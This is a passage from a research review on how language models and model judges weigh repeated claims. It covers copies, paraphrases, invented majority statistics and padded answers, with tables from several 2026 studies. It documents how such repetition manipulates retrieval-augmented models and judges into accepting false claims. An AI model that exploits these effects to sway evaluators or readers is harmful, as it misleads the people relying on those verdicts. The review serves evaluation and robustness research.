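The initial log-odds compare the proposed answer with the model's own answer before the model receives any evidence. The push is the effect of the evidence, and w is the weight the model gives its initial view. A reader who follows Bayes' theorem has a w of 1. On arithmetic problems, Kawada and Kellis measured values of w between 0.20 and 0.65 in nine models, so all nine gave too little weight to their initial view.

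Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.9 and the proposed answer 0.1. The initial log-odds for the proposed answer are −2.20. With w = 1, the model changes its answer only if the push is greater than 2.20, but with w = 0.5, anything above 1.10 is enough. If the answers start out equally plausible, as in Schuster and colleagues' experiment, the initial log-odds are 0 and almost any push decides the answer.

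Kawada and Kellis also found that several pieces of evidence had less effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose, for illustration, that a first assertion has a push of 1 and each repetition adds half as much as the one before. The total then approaches 2 but never exceeds it. A model with w = 0.5 would change its answer after the second assertion, while one with w = 1 would never change it, however often the assertion was repeated.

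Schuster and colleagues' models also had to choose one of the two answers. The researchers repeated the comparison of source types with a third option, "Can't be answered". Its average probability ranged from 0.2% to about 59% across models, and 11 of the 13 models ranked the sources as before. The researchers did not offer this option in the repetition experiment, so a model that chose a repeated answer there might have declined to answer if it could.

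### Newer models

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 models, several of them much newer than Schuster and colleagues', on invented cases, such as whether a binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. In one set of tests, a report appeared once, then twice. Next, a second speaker passed on the same original record. Finally, the second speaker's report came from a separate record. Each step changed only one thing, so the researchers could separate the effects of repetition, an additional speaker and additional evidence.

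They also tested whether models used a source's past accuracy. Two sources disagreed, one with seven of eight earlier reports correct and the other with four of eight. The researchers then swapped these track records. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each change altered how often the model chose a particular answer.

| Model | Report repeated | Another speaker, same record | Separate record | Track records swapped |
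|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.0 | +5.7 | +58.7 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.0 | +8.3 | +20.0 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | +6.7 | +35.0 | +73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +17.3 | +9.7 | +27.0 | +33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | +2.7 | +1.3 | +75.0 | +6.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | +42.3 | +100.0 |

Separate evidence had a larger effect than repetition alone in all six models. Repeating a report had no statistically clear effect on seven of the 11 models with usable repetition results. Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest positive effect, at 17 points. Repetition moved GPT-6 Sol by 23 points in the opposite direction from separate evidence, as if the repeat counted against the claim. Treating a repeat this way is also a mistake if it contains no reason for doubt.

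These results are very different from Schuster and colleagues', but they do not show that newer models have overcome the problem. Zhang and colleagues stated which original record each report came from, while Schuster and colleagues gave only the name of the source. Zhang and colleagues also asked which answer the evidence supported better, which may have encouraged the models to consider where the reports came from. Their measure could also miss changes in confidence. If repetition raised a model's confidence in its answer from 60% to 90%, the model would choose the same answer and the measured effect would be zero.

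The last column of the table shows that a model can recognize a credible source without relying on it. The track records alone favour the better source by odds of 7 to 1, and Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol both identified that source at least 99% of the time. Swapping the records always changed GPT-6 Sol's answer but never changed Qwen3.8-27B's.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found that one source can outweigh several that agree if it gives details about how it reached its answer. They had six models read a workplace conversation in which four sources estimated a figure such as a company's customer retention rate. A lone dissenter who gave only a number had almost no influence. When the dissenter also described a plausible method and gave statistics, four of the six models moved more than halfway from the other sources' estimate to the dissenter's.

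This detail was not always evidence of quality. The models gave dissenters nearly as much weight when their statistics were impossible, such as a margin of error far too narrow for the sample size. The additional text alone does not explain the effect, because jargon from an unsuitable field had little influence.

### Reasoning before answering

Schuster and colleagues measured the probabilities of A and B immediately after the prompt, so the models could not reason before answering. The downloadable models that Zhang and colleagues tested also answered with reasoning switched off. A model that wrote out its reasoning might detect that both tables came from the same user and discount one.

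Evidence from a simpler task suggests that reasoning can help. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) gave three Qwen models the results of coin tosses, either as a full record or as a summary, and estimated how many tosses' worth of weight the models gave them. When the models answered directly, they gave a record of 64 tosses the weight of 17 to 30 tosses, and a summary the weight of 16 to 107. After reasoning, they gave the evidence about the right weight, 58 to 67 tosses, regardless of its form. But coin tosses are easy to count, and each one is a separate piece of evidence. With retrieved documents, a model also has to work out which ones to count, and careful counting would not help if it treated five reprints as five sources.

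Models can also identify a problem while reasoning and then fail to act on it. In one of Pradhan and Goley's examples, most sources put a retention rate at about 82%, while an analyst claimed 49% with an impossibly narrow margin of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the margin suspicious in its reasoning, but still gave the analyst's figure significant weight and estimated 52% to 55%.

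## Copies, paraphrases and independent documents

When five retrieved documents agree, they may be reprints of one story, rewritten versions of it, or reports by people who gathered their information separately. By the Bayesian standard, only the separate reports add much evidence, so a generator should give them more weight than copies. Two experiments from 2026 appear to disagree about whether generators do this. In one, paraphrases of a single document changed models' answers more often than documents from different web pages did. In the other, copies and paraphrases made almost no difference, while documents of different kinds made answers much more accurate.

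### Paraphrases on contested questions

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) introduced GroupQA, a set of 1,635 yes-or-no questions on which web pages disagree, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. GPT-4o wrote the questions. To collect evidence, Naphade turned each question into a statement and its denial, searched Google for both, and kept the most relevant paragraph from each page. Language models then labelled the 15,058 paragraphs as supporting yes or no. The average question has about 4.5 paragraphs for yes and 4.7 for no. The prompts left out web addresses and dates, so a model saw only the text.

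Naphade first asked four models each question without documents. In the main comparison, the models then received up to ten paragraphs, all opposing their first answer. These paragraphs either came from different pages or were a language model's rewordings of a single paragraph. The table shows how often the models changed their answers and, when they did, how many paragraphs it took on average.

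| Model | Changed by distinct documents | Changed by paraphrases | Distinct documents needed | Paraphrases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases changed more answers in all four models, but distinct documents changed answers sooner. When distinct documents changed Llama's answer, it took an average of 1.27 to do so, which means at least 73% of those changes came with the first document. Distinct documents had the larger effect when the prompt contained one or two documents, and paraphrases overtook them only as more documents were added.

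Naphade calls this an illusory truth effect and suggests that models confuse repetition with consensus. The figures come from a random subset of 200 questions, so chance alone could move each percentage by several points. Gaps of 6 to 12 points are therefore moderate evidence for any single model, but chance is a less likely explanation because all four gaps are in the same direction.

### Whether the documents explain the result

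The two conditions differed in more than repetition. Language models had graded each paragraph as strong, medium or weak, depending on whether it contained evidence such as citations, data or expert testimony. They graded about 75% as weak and 9% as strong. Naphade considered these grades too subjective to use in the experiments, so the comparison did not control for paragraph quality.

Differences in document quality could favor either distinct documents or paraphrases. Suppose one document in ten is strong and a single strong document is enough to change an answer. Five distinct documents would then include a strong one 41% of the time, while five paraphrases of a randomly chosen document would be strong only 10% of the time. Under these assumptions, distinct documents should change the answer much more often, which makes the advantage of paraphrases more surprising. But if the paraphrased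 document was better than average, for example because the search engine had ranked it first, the paraphrases would repeat good evidence while the distinct set would mix it with weak evidence.

Rewording may also have improved the text. Paragraphs taken from web pages can be fragments. In one published example, the evidence that diamond mining does not help local economies is an entry from a list of references. A language model asked to rewrite a fragment will usually produce complete sentences, and may state the conclusion more plainly than the original. Naphade could have controlled for this by having the same model reword every distinct document once.

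The number of documents is another problem. The average question had fewer than five paragraphs on each side, so the distinct set would often have run out well before the tenth document, while a language model can write as many paraphrases as the experimenter wants. A longer series gives an answer more chances to change, which could explain why paraphrases changed more answers in total and took longer to do so.

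Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent, though most of the discrepancies don't affect the comparison of paraphrases with distinct documents. The text gives 1,948 candidate questions before filtering, but a table gives 1,883. The text describes two models that had to agree on each paragraph's label, while the appendix mentions one.

A more serious discrepancy concerns the claim that larger models are harder to influence. Naphade supports it with average shifts in probability, supposedly regardless of direction, of 0.0074 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.075 for DeepSeek-R1-8B. But these values nearly match the changes in the average probability of "yes", in which shifts towards yes and towards no cancel out. By that measure Gemini hardly moved, from 0.640 to 0.641, yet it changed its answer more often than any other model. A separate curve fitted to ten models predicts a much smaller relative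 difference, with a shift of 0.18 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.12 for one with 70 billion. Model size accounted for less than half of the variation.

### When both sides are present

Retrieved documents on a contested question rarely all oppose the model's first answer. When the four models received all the paragraphs from both sides of a question, they changed only 10% to 22% of their answers.

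Naphade also repeated the comparison starting with one document on each side, then adding more documents to one side. Answers changed much less often than before, and each additional paraphrase had less effect than the last. For Llama-3.1-70B, distinct documents now had more influence than paraphrases. The detailed results support this only for Llama, though the paper's discussion presents it as true of models in general. For the smaller models, paraphrases still had more influence in some tests.

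In the Eastmere case, this suggests that including the laboratory's denial in the prompt would weaken the effect of the reprints, even if they still outnumbered it. The model could then compare the reprints with a document that contradicts them, rather than only with its own first guess.

A model's own account would not reveal whether repetition had changed its answer. Naphade asked Llama which document would change its answer most if removed, then removed each document in turn to check. Llama named the right document for only 26% of 200 questions.

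### Facts that nobody disputes

Ross and colleagues tested models on documents that didn't disagree, about events the models had no prior knowledge of. They used FictionalQA, a collection of 1,500 documents about 100 invented events, written as news stories, social media posts, corporate documents, encyclopedia entries and blog posts. Their main test has 1,900 questions, each with a short answer supported by at least one document of every type. They counted a document as support only if GPT-4o could answer the question from it alone. Without documents, the four models they tested answered at most 4% of the questions correctly.

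Each model answered every question using one to five documents, which were identical copies of one document, paraphrases of it, or the original together with documents of other types. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column is for a single encyclopedia entry and covers a slightly larger set of questions.

| Model | One document | Five copies | Five paraphrases | Five types of document | One encyclopedia entry |
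|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.2 | 52.5 | 56.7 | 77.2 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.6 | 66.3 | 67.3 | 86.9 | 84.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6 | 72.1 | 71.6 | 87.8 | 84.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.9 | 68.2 | 67.7 | 80.1 | 82.4 |

Five copies of a document gave no better accuracy than one, and slightly worse accuracy for the 3B model. Using different types of document raised accuracy by 11 to 24 points, and the smallest model gained the most. Accuracy with copies and accuracy with paraphrases differed by at most 4 points.

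Comparing several paraphrases with a single original slightly understates how much the extra paraphrases helped. Scores were 2 to 6 points lower with one paraphrase than with the document it came from, probably because rewording had lost or obscured some details. Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.9% with one paraphrase and 71.6% with five, so the later versions may have restored what the first one lost without adding anything beyond the original.

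The large gain from different documents may arise because some document types are easier to read, so it doesn't show that models give credit for independent confirmation. Ross and colleagues attribute the gain to the variety of types, but readability is a simpler explanation. Averaged over the four models, a single encyclopedia entry led to a correct answer 80% of the time and a single social media post 53% of the time. Every set with all five types includes an encyclopedia entry. For Gemma, that entry alone did as well as all five documents, and for the two larger Llama models it came within about 3 points.

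Ross and colleagues ruled out one version of this explanation, that added documents help only because they state the expected answer word for word. They found 252 questions for which none of the documents contained the answer's wording, even in a different order. On these questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 41.7% with one document, 42.9% with five copies and 64.7% with five types of document. But a document can explain a fact clearly without using the expected words, so the test doesn't control for differences in clarity. Five separately written news stories would be a better control. FictionalQA has about five for each event, though they may not all report the same facts.

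A model judge accepted any answer that contained the expected one, even if it also included other information. With more documents, answers became longer, and the share that matched the expected answer exactly fell somewhat in every condition. The improvement therefore means that more responses contained the expected answer, not that they gave it more precisely.

An earlier experiment with real facts gave a similar result for copies. In CUE-R, as Ross and colleagues describe it, Jain and Vedam (2026) duplicated a retrieved passage word for word. The share of correct answers stayed the same, but the models attributed their answers to different documents. The models could answer about 20% of the questions without any documents, so prior knowledge could have hidden a small effect.

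### Why a second message adds less than the first

In Kawada and Kellis's formula, a model discounts its current view by a weight w before the evidence moves it towards a proposed answer. The formula explains why, on contested questions, each extra document has less effect than the last.

They tested the formula with more than ten million trials on 12 models, on subjects from arithmetic to genetics. Models were more easily persuaded by proposals they already found plausible. For example, the answer to 4 × 28 + 15 is 127. A calculator that wrongly reports 137 is more likely to mislead a model than one that reports 138, because 137 has the right last digit and is the kind of mistake a model might make on its own.

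GroupQA's questions were easy to influence in this sense. Before the models saw any documents, their average uncertainty was about equivalent to being 72% to 78% sure of an answer. After a discount, little of that confidence is left to offset the first document, which is consistent with how many answers a single document changed.

Kawada and Kellis treat each later message as acting on a view that earlier messages have changed. Suppose a model gives an answer a 10% probability, w is 0.5, and every message proposing the answer has a push of 2. The second column below shows the result of applying the formula once for each message. The other columns show what Bayes' theorem would give with the same push.

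| Messages received | Formula with w = 0.5 | Bayes, independent messages | Bayes, copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 71% | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 92% | 86% | 45% |
| 3 | 96% | 98% | 45% |

The shrinking steps in the second column match the diminishing effect Kawada and Kellis measured, but they don't show that a model has recognized a repeat. The formula discounts a second message whether it is a copy or an independent report, so the same model would overweight copies and, in a long enough series, underweight independent reports.

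Their results also suggest that a model could recognize a copy and still be influenced by it. On logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it still adopted it in 93% to 100% of cases when it was presented as evidence. Shao and colleagues describe a similar result from a medical experiment by Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in which models gave several publications too much credit even when they recognized that all of them reported the same trial.

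### Comparison with exact answers

Shao and colleagues built a test that has a correct level of confidence to compare a model's with, which GroupQA and FictionalQA lack. A hidden fact is either true or false, with a starting probability of 25%, 50% or 75% that it is true. Two sources each provide three reports about it, and each report is right 65% of the time. The correlation between the errors in one source's reports is 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1, and at 1 the later reports repeat the first. The prompt gives all these numbers and names the source of every report, so the researchers could calculate the correct probability exactly.

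They gave 2,976 such cases to four commercial models. Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but two cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all but one. These two models neither counted copies as new evidence nor dismissed reports just because they shared a source.

When three reports from one source agreed, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them too much weight at every level of correlation, while the other smaller model made the opposite error.

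| Correlation between errors | Correct weight, in independent reports | Weight given by Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

In the last row, Haiku treated three repeats almost like three independent reports. This weight would raise a starting probability of 50% to 86% instead of 65%. Two older downloadable models, Qwen2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B, overcounted even more, with weights of 3.4 and 5.5 where the correct weight was 1. GPT-6 Luna mostly ignored the reports, returning the starting probability unchanged in just over half of its answers.

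Part of the difference between the models may come from whether they reasoned before answering. Opus and Sol did, while Luna and Haiku had reasoning switched off, although Haiku could write out some working in its reply. In a later run on 998 of the cases, Shao and colleagues told the models not to show any reasoning. Haiku's replies shrank from an average of 189 tokens (words or parts of words) to 15, and the number of answers within 0.001 of the exact probability fell from 375 to 75. By contrast, Naphade found that step-by-step reasoning shifted probabilities by less than half a percentage point. But Naphade asked those models to reason after they had already answered once, so their reasoning may only have justified that first answer. GroupQA also gave them nothing to calculate with.

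The near-perfect scores depend on information that no retrieval system receives. Shao and colleagues also tested the models with only a verbal description of how the reports depend on each other, withholding the numbers. Opus then came within 0.001 of the exact answer in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435, whereas both had done so in all 998 with the numbers. The misses shouldn't be counted as failures, because the models no longer had enough information to calculate the exact answer. The original result measures how well a model weighs reports when it is given their relationships, and doesn't test the harder task of working out those relationships from documents.

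In some cases, the researchers also replaced one report with either a new report, an exact copy or a paraphrase. Opus and Sol responded to a new report by the correct amount. They gave copies and paraphrases the same weight, to within 0.0006. So rewording a copy adds no weight for these models, at least when the prompt names the original of each report.

A model can also discount reports too much when it knows they share a source. When Shao and colleagues told the models to count only the first report from each source, Opus and Sol followed the instruction exactly. When the reports were actually independent, these two models' answers were typically off by about 21 percentage points. The same instruction helped Haiku when correlation was high and hurt it when correlation was low.

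### What models do with information about origins

Several studies have tested whether telling models where reports came from changes how the models count them. Like the study by Shao and colleagues, *Copies or Sources?* by Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) uses an exact Bayesian answer. A language model combined reports from independent sensors. Some reports were copies, which should add nothing, and others ranged from near-copies to summaries written by a model. Adding statements about sources to the prompt sometimes weakened the effect of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds. This change is in the wrong direction but small, enough to move a belief of 50% by 1 to 3 percentage points.

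In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang and colleagues found a large effect for separate records, but it depended on the rest of the prompt. In a further test, they varied the sources' independence, past accuracy and quality of current evidence, and measured the average effect of independence across all combinations.

| Model | Effect of a separate record, other factors fixed | Effect of independence, averaged over combinations |
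|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0 points | 70.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.0 points | 55.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 58.7 points | 8.7 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 42.3 points | 0.7 points |

GPT-5.4 gave independence about the same weight in both tests, while GPT-6 Sol almost ignored it in the second. GPT-6 Sol may have relied on the sources' track records instead, since swapping these had reversed all its answers in another test. A result from one kind of prompt therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a model will discount copies in general.

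The layout of the information also matters. Zhang and colleagues restated the facts about each report for three Qwen models, first in ordinary prose and then organized by source and original record. The organized version increased the effect of a separate record by 9 to 11 points in the two 27B models. Adding a rule about how to weigh evidence raised that effect from 36 to 58 points in the 9B model. The models had the same facts each time, so part of the weakness lay in how they used them.

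### Why the results differ

| Study | Facts in question | What the researchers repeated | Outcome measured | Effect of repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naphade | Real and contested | Paraphrases | Whether the answer changed | Larger than that of distinct documents |
| Ross and colleagues | Invented and uncontested | Copies and paraphrases | Whether the answer was correct | Almost none |
| Schuster and colleagues | Invented and contested | Copies | Probability of each answer | About 30 points |
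| Zhang and colleagues | Invented and contested | A report with a stated origin | Which answer the model chose | Small in most models |
| Shao and colleagues | Invented and uncertain | Reports with a stated correlation | Distance from the exact probability | Correctly discounted by two models, overcounted by three |

The effect of repetition probably depends most on whether the documents disagree. In Ross and colleagues' experiment, no document supported a competing answer, so a model failed only when it could not find or understand the right answer. A second copy of a document is no easier to understand than the first. When a model has to choose between two answers, repetition can change which one it chooses, and the effect will be largest when the two start out about equally likely.

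Ross and colleagues recorded only whether an answer was correct, so they could have missed an effect that both kinds of experiment share. Their results show that copies don't help models find facts, but leave open whether copies make models more certain of them.

Rewording a repeated claim may not matter much. Naphade did not test exact copies, so GroupQA cannot show that paraphrases are more persuasive than copies. Ross and colleagues tested both and found little difference, and Schuster and colleagues found a large effect with exact copies alone. Paraphrases may still be more dangerous in practice because deduplication software is less likely to catch them.

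"Distinct" also means something different in each study. Naphade's distinct documents came from different web pages, some of which may have relied on the same research or press release. Metales and colleagues found that such hidden dependence is common in news and tested how models respond to it when judging claims. FictionalQA's documents describe invented events, so nobody gathered information about them. Only Zhang and colleagues and Shao and colleagues controlled whether reports were independent, and both told the models which original each report came from. They had to because, as Bara shows, the text of reports cannot in general show whether they are independent.

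The clearest overcounting occurred in older downloadable models and in Haiku without its reasoning mode, while the two most accurate models were recent and reasoned before answering. No study has tested whether recent reasoning models treat copies differently from independent reports when given a realistic set of retrieved documents with unstated origins.

An experiment of that kind could use two competing claims about an invented town, such as Eastmere. One claim would always have a single report behind it, and the other would have one to five. These reports would be exact copies, paraphrases or separately gathered test results, all written by the same model and similarly clear. Researchers would record the tested model's answer and confidence, and run each set with and without a note saying where the reports came from. If confidence rose equally for copies and separate results only when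 the note was missing, the model would be failing to recognize copies. If it rose equally even with the note, the problem would be how the model weighs them.

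## Language models as judges of repeated claims

A model judge may check a claim against a set of reports, choose the better of two answers, or cast one vote in a panel of judges. Frequency takes a different form in each job. When a judge checks the claim about Eastmere's water, frequency is the number of reports in the set that repeat it. When a judge compares two answers about the water, the prompt may mention that most people prefer one of them, or one answer may state its main point several times. In a panel, frequency is the number of judges that give the same verdict, which the developer counts.

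### Checking a claim against reports

Metales and colleagues tested how copies affect judges that check claims. A judge read one or more news reports and answered whether a claim was true or false. Each report was a single sentence, such as "Ta Tasken was born in the city of Lima", under the name of an invented newspaper. The main test used 80 false claims about invented people for each arrangement of reports. These claims were false only because they contradicted facts the researchers had made up, so no judge could have identified them as false. The judges accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones. The test therefore measures how much evidence a judge requires to accept a claim, not how well it detects false claims.

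Two of the judges, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and phi4 (14 billion), ran locally in compressed versions. The others were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows the percentage of false claims that each judge accepted, with a margin of error of up to 11 points.

| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
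| Three copies, three newspapers | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Three copies, one newspaper | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Three wordings, three newspapers | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Three copies and a note that they are one source | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |
| Three copies and a table of their origins | 42 | 88 | 49 | 1 |
| Ten copies | 44 | 50 | 100 | 85 |
| Ten copies and the note | 51 | 57 | 20 | 0 |

Three copies from different newspapers raised the two local judges' acceptance from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% for phi4. Neither judge rejected a claim it had accepted after one report. The rises for the Gemini judges were not statistically significant. Flash accepted 93% of the claims after one report, which left little room for a rise. Pro accepted 22 claims it had rejected after one report, but rejected 12 it had accepted.

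These figures show how often verdicts changed, not how much the judges' confidence changed. The 80 claims were all of the same kind. If a judge's confidence in them was just below the level at which it answers "true", a small increase could have changed most of its verdicts.

The researchers also repeated some of the tests with "unsure" as a third option. phi4 then called 33% of the claims true after one report and 96% after three copies, so the forced choice between true and false had not caused the effect. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the forced choice had hidden most of the effect. With "unsure" available, Pro called 11% of the claims true after one report, 59% after three copies and 100% after three differently worded reports.

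The judges responded to different features of the reports. Llama 3.2 accepted copies only when they carried different newspapers' names. For phi4, 41 points of the rise came from repeating the report under one name, and the other 28 came from spreading the copies over three names. Pro accepted differently worded reports more often than identical ones.

Some rise in acceptance may be justified in these tests, because the prompt did not give the reports' origin and two reporters could independently write the same short sentence. Other tests added a note stating that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and therefore one source. Acceptance should then have returned to its level after a single report, but it did not for any of the four judges. Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted nearly as many claims as they had without the note. Flash accepted 79% of claims with three copies but only 20%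 with ten, although there was one source in both cases.

Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims with the note, whereas a judge that counted sources would have treated the reprints as one report and accepted about 64%. Pro also rejected every true claim about an invented person when the note was present, although no report contradicted any of them. The note seems to have worked as a general warning, so Pro may not have understood the copies better than the other judges did. Other tests support this reading. Telling Pro that differently worded reports were rewrites of one story lowered its acceptance from 100% to 36%, but falsely telling it that identical copies were independent did not significantly raise its acceptance.

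Pro's rejections look less extreme when compared with its answers when it could choose "unsure". It then chose "unsure" for every claim with the note, compared with 89% of claims after a single report without a note. Declining to decide is a reasonable response to one unverified report. A further test could add a similar note to a single report, stating that the report reprints a wire story. If acceptance fell to zero there too, the cause would be the note's wording rather than the number of sources.

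The two local judges, phi4 and Llama 3.2, accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three. Prompt length does not explain this for phi4, which accepted 93% of the claims when the prompt contained three copies and seven unrelated reports. It may explain it for Llama 3.2, whose acceptance rate dropped to 40% in that test. Some of phi4's answers were cut off before the verdict, but excluding them only raises its acceptance rate after ten copies from 50% to 61%.

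phi4 may have treated a long run of identical sentences as suspicious. When the names on three identical reports were Reuters, AP and BBC News, it accepted 55% of the claims, compared with 90% for invented newspapers, and Pro's acceptance fell from 76% to 50%. Three rival organizations rarely publish exactly the same sentence. Even so, both local judges accepted far more claims after ten copies than after one report.

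Prior knowledge limited the effect of copies. When false claims contradicted well-known facts, phi4 accepted 7% of them with no reports and 24% with three copies. Its acceptance of true updates to known facts rose similarly, from 5% to 20%, so a judge that resists repeated falsehoods in this way will also resist repeated corrections.

These judges are smaller or older than the leading models of late 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol discounted copies correctly in Shao and colleagues' tests, but nobody seems to have run the newspaper test on models that strong.

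### Claims about what most people prefer

A judge that compares two answers usually does not see several reports of the same claim. Researchers have instead added a sentence to the prompt saying that most people prefer one of the answers. The judge's resulting tendency to choose that answer is called bandwagon bias.

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) ran one of the early tests in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*. They had 16 models compare answers to 50 questions and added invented statistics, such as "85% believe that System Star is better." They assumed that an unbiased judge would choose the answer named in the statistic about 25% of the time, as they calculated a random judge would. That baseline could make a good judge look biased. If the statistic named the better answer as often as the worse one, a judge that ignored it and always chose the better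 answer would choose the named answer half the time.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, avoided this problem by comparing a judge's verdicts on the same pair of answers with and without the statistic. Their CALM tests cover 12 possible biases. When they added the statistic, six judges kept 61% to 79% of their verdicts. But these judges repeated only 86% to 93% of their verdicts when given exactly the same prompt twice. The difference between the two rates suggests that the statistic itself changed 13 to 31 verdicts in every 100.

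Models that could recognize the bandwagon statistic as a source of bias were still swayed by it. When asked to identify the bias in a prompt, GPT-4-Turbo found the bandwagon sentence in 100% of cases and Claude 3.5 in 92%. As judges, they were among the most affected models, changing about 22 and 31 of every 100 verdicts, respectively.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) repeated most of the CALM tests on newer judges. The researchers used 439 pairs of answers and told the judges that 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of people preferred the worse one. They also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. The table shows how many verdicts per 100 changed because of the claimed majority, after subtracting the number that changed when the researchers resent the same prompt.

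| Judge | Type | Verdicts changed per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Language model, older | 15 |
| GPT-4o | Language model, older | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Language model, 2026 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language model, 2026 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Language model, 2026 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Language model, 2026 | 6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Language model, 2026 | 6 |
| Jev | Typed decision model | 20 |
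| Perplexity Decider | Typed decision model | 26 |
| Clef | Typed decision model | 27 |

The 2026 language models changed few verdicts, but part of the apparent improvement since 2024 may come from differences between the tests. GPT-4o changed only 3 verdicts in Lukassen and colleagues' test, as few as most of the newer models, but about 13 by CALM's figures. The two studies used different randomness settings, and Lukassen and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers, which CALM's data had kept fixed.

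The effect was much larger on most of the eight typed decision models tested, although it ranged from 3 to 27 changed verdicts. Perplexity Decider and Clef are both adaptations of Qwen3.8-27B, which changed only 6. Something in the adaptation must have made the claimed majority more influential, but the experiment cannot show whether it was the additional training, the form of the request or the absence of a written explanation. In one published example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote in its explanation that popularity is not a measure of accuracy and then chose the better answer, whereas a model that returns only a probability writes no explanation first.

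The size of the claimed majority also affected the typed decision models. All eight kept fewer verdicts when the prompt claimed 90% support than when it claimed 60%. Among the 2026 language models, the median share of unchanged verdicts fell only from 93% to 89%. Models that treated the sentence as evidence would be expected to respond to the size of the majority. This can be sensible, because a genuine poll of readers would be relevant to which answer readers prefer. The instructions told the judges to ignore the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants, but did not tell them to ignore other people's opinions. The response is harder to defend when the question has a definite answer, or when the prompt gives no reason to believe the statistic.

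Two studies tested whether models judge better when they reason before giving a verdict. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared the same models with and without a reasoning step and found them more robust with it, including against claimed majorities. But *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a false majority claim caused large drops in accuracy even for DeepSeek-R1, the strongest reasoning model it tested. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on factual questions, but about the same on questions of human preference. In its written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 often assessed the answers first, then considered the majority's opinion and revised its assessment to fit.

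The studies may disagree because they compared different things. Switching reasoning on and off changes only one feature of a model, while a reasoning model and an ordinary model may differ in many other ways. Reasoning could probably help more on the factual questions, since a judge can check a calculation but has no similar way to check which answer people like.

### Repetition within an answer

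An answer can also repeat its own claim. If an answer about Eastmere mentions the excess lead in its opening, its second paragraph and its conclusion, a judge might rate the claim as truer or the answer as better. Repetition also makes the answer longer, and length affects many judges' ratings.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) includes an early test of how model judges respond to repetition. The researchers lengthened 23 answers by repeating items in a list, then asked judges to compare them with the originals. The judges correctly called two identical answers a tie, but often preferred a repetitive version to its original. GPT-4 made this mistake much less often than GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1. The researchers interpreted the result as a preference for long answers, but since every repetitive answer was also longer, the judges could equally have preferred the repetition.

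Newer judges tend to prefer answers without repetition. Lukassen and colleagues tested judges on pairs of correct answers to mathematics and science questions, where one answer was clearer than the other. GPT-4-Turbo had padded one answer in each pair with redundant sentences. When the clearer answer was padded, the 2026 language models chose it less often, and their median accuracy fell from 97% to 85%. By contrast, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured the padded answer, so its accuracy rose from 86% to 95%. When the less clear answer was padded, the newer judges' accuracy barely changed.

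The researchers had to test padding on both answers. If they had padded only the less clear answer, as CALM did, the newer judges would have seemed unaffected, because a bias against padding causes no visible mistake when the padded answer is the one the judge should reject anyway.

The judges may have been right to prefer the other answer, since padding can make a clear explanation tedious and they were asked to assess general quality, not truth. But they were also told not to let length influence them. The result shows that these judges no longer favour answers for restating content, but not whether repetition makes the content more believable to them.

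Preferences about length also differ between models. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that Llama and two Gemini models tended to prefer expanded answers, Claude slightly preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was almost neutral. When the longer answer was the only complete one, every judge chose it at least 88% of the time. An experimenter therefore has to measure how each judge responds to length before attributing a change in its judgments to repetition. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) partly controls for length in its tests of other biases by excluding pairs in which the rejected answer is more than twice as long as the better one, but the answers in the remaining pairs can still differ greatly in length.

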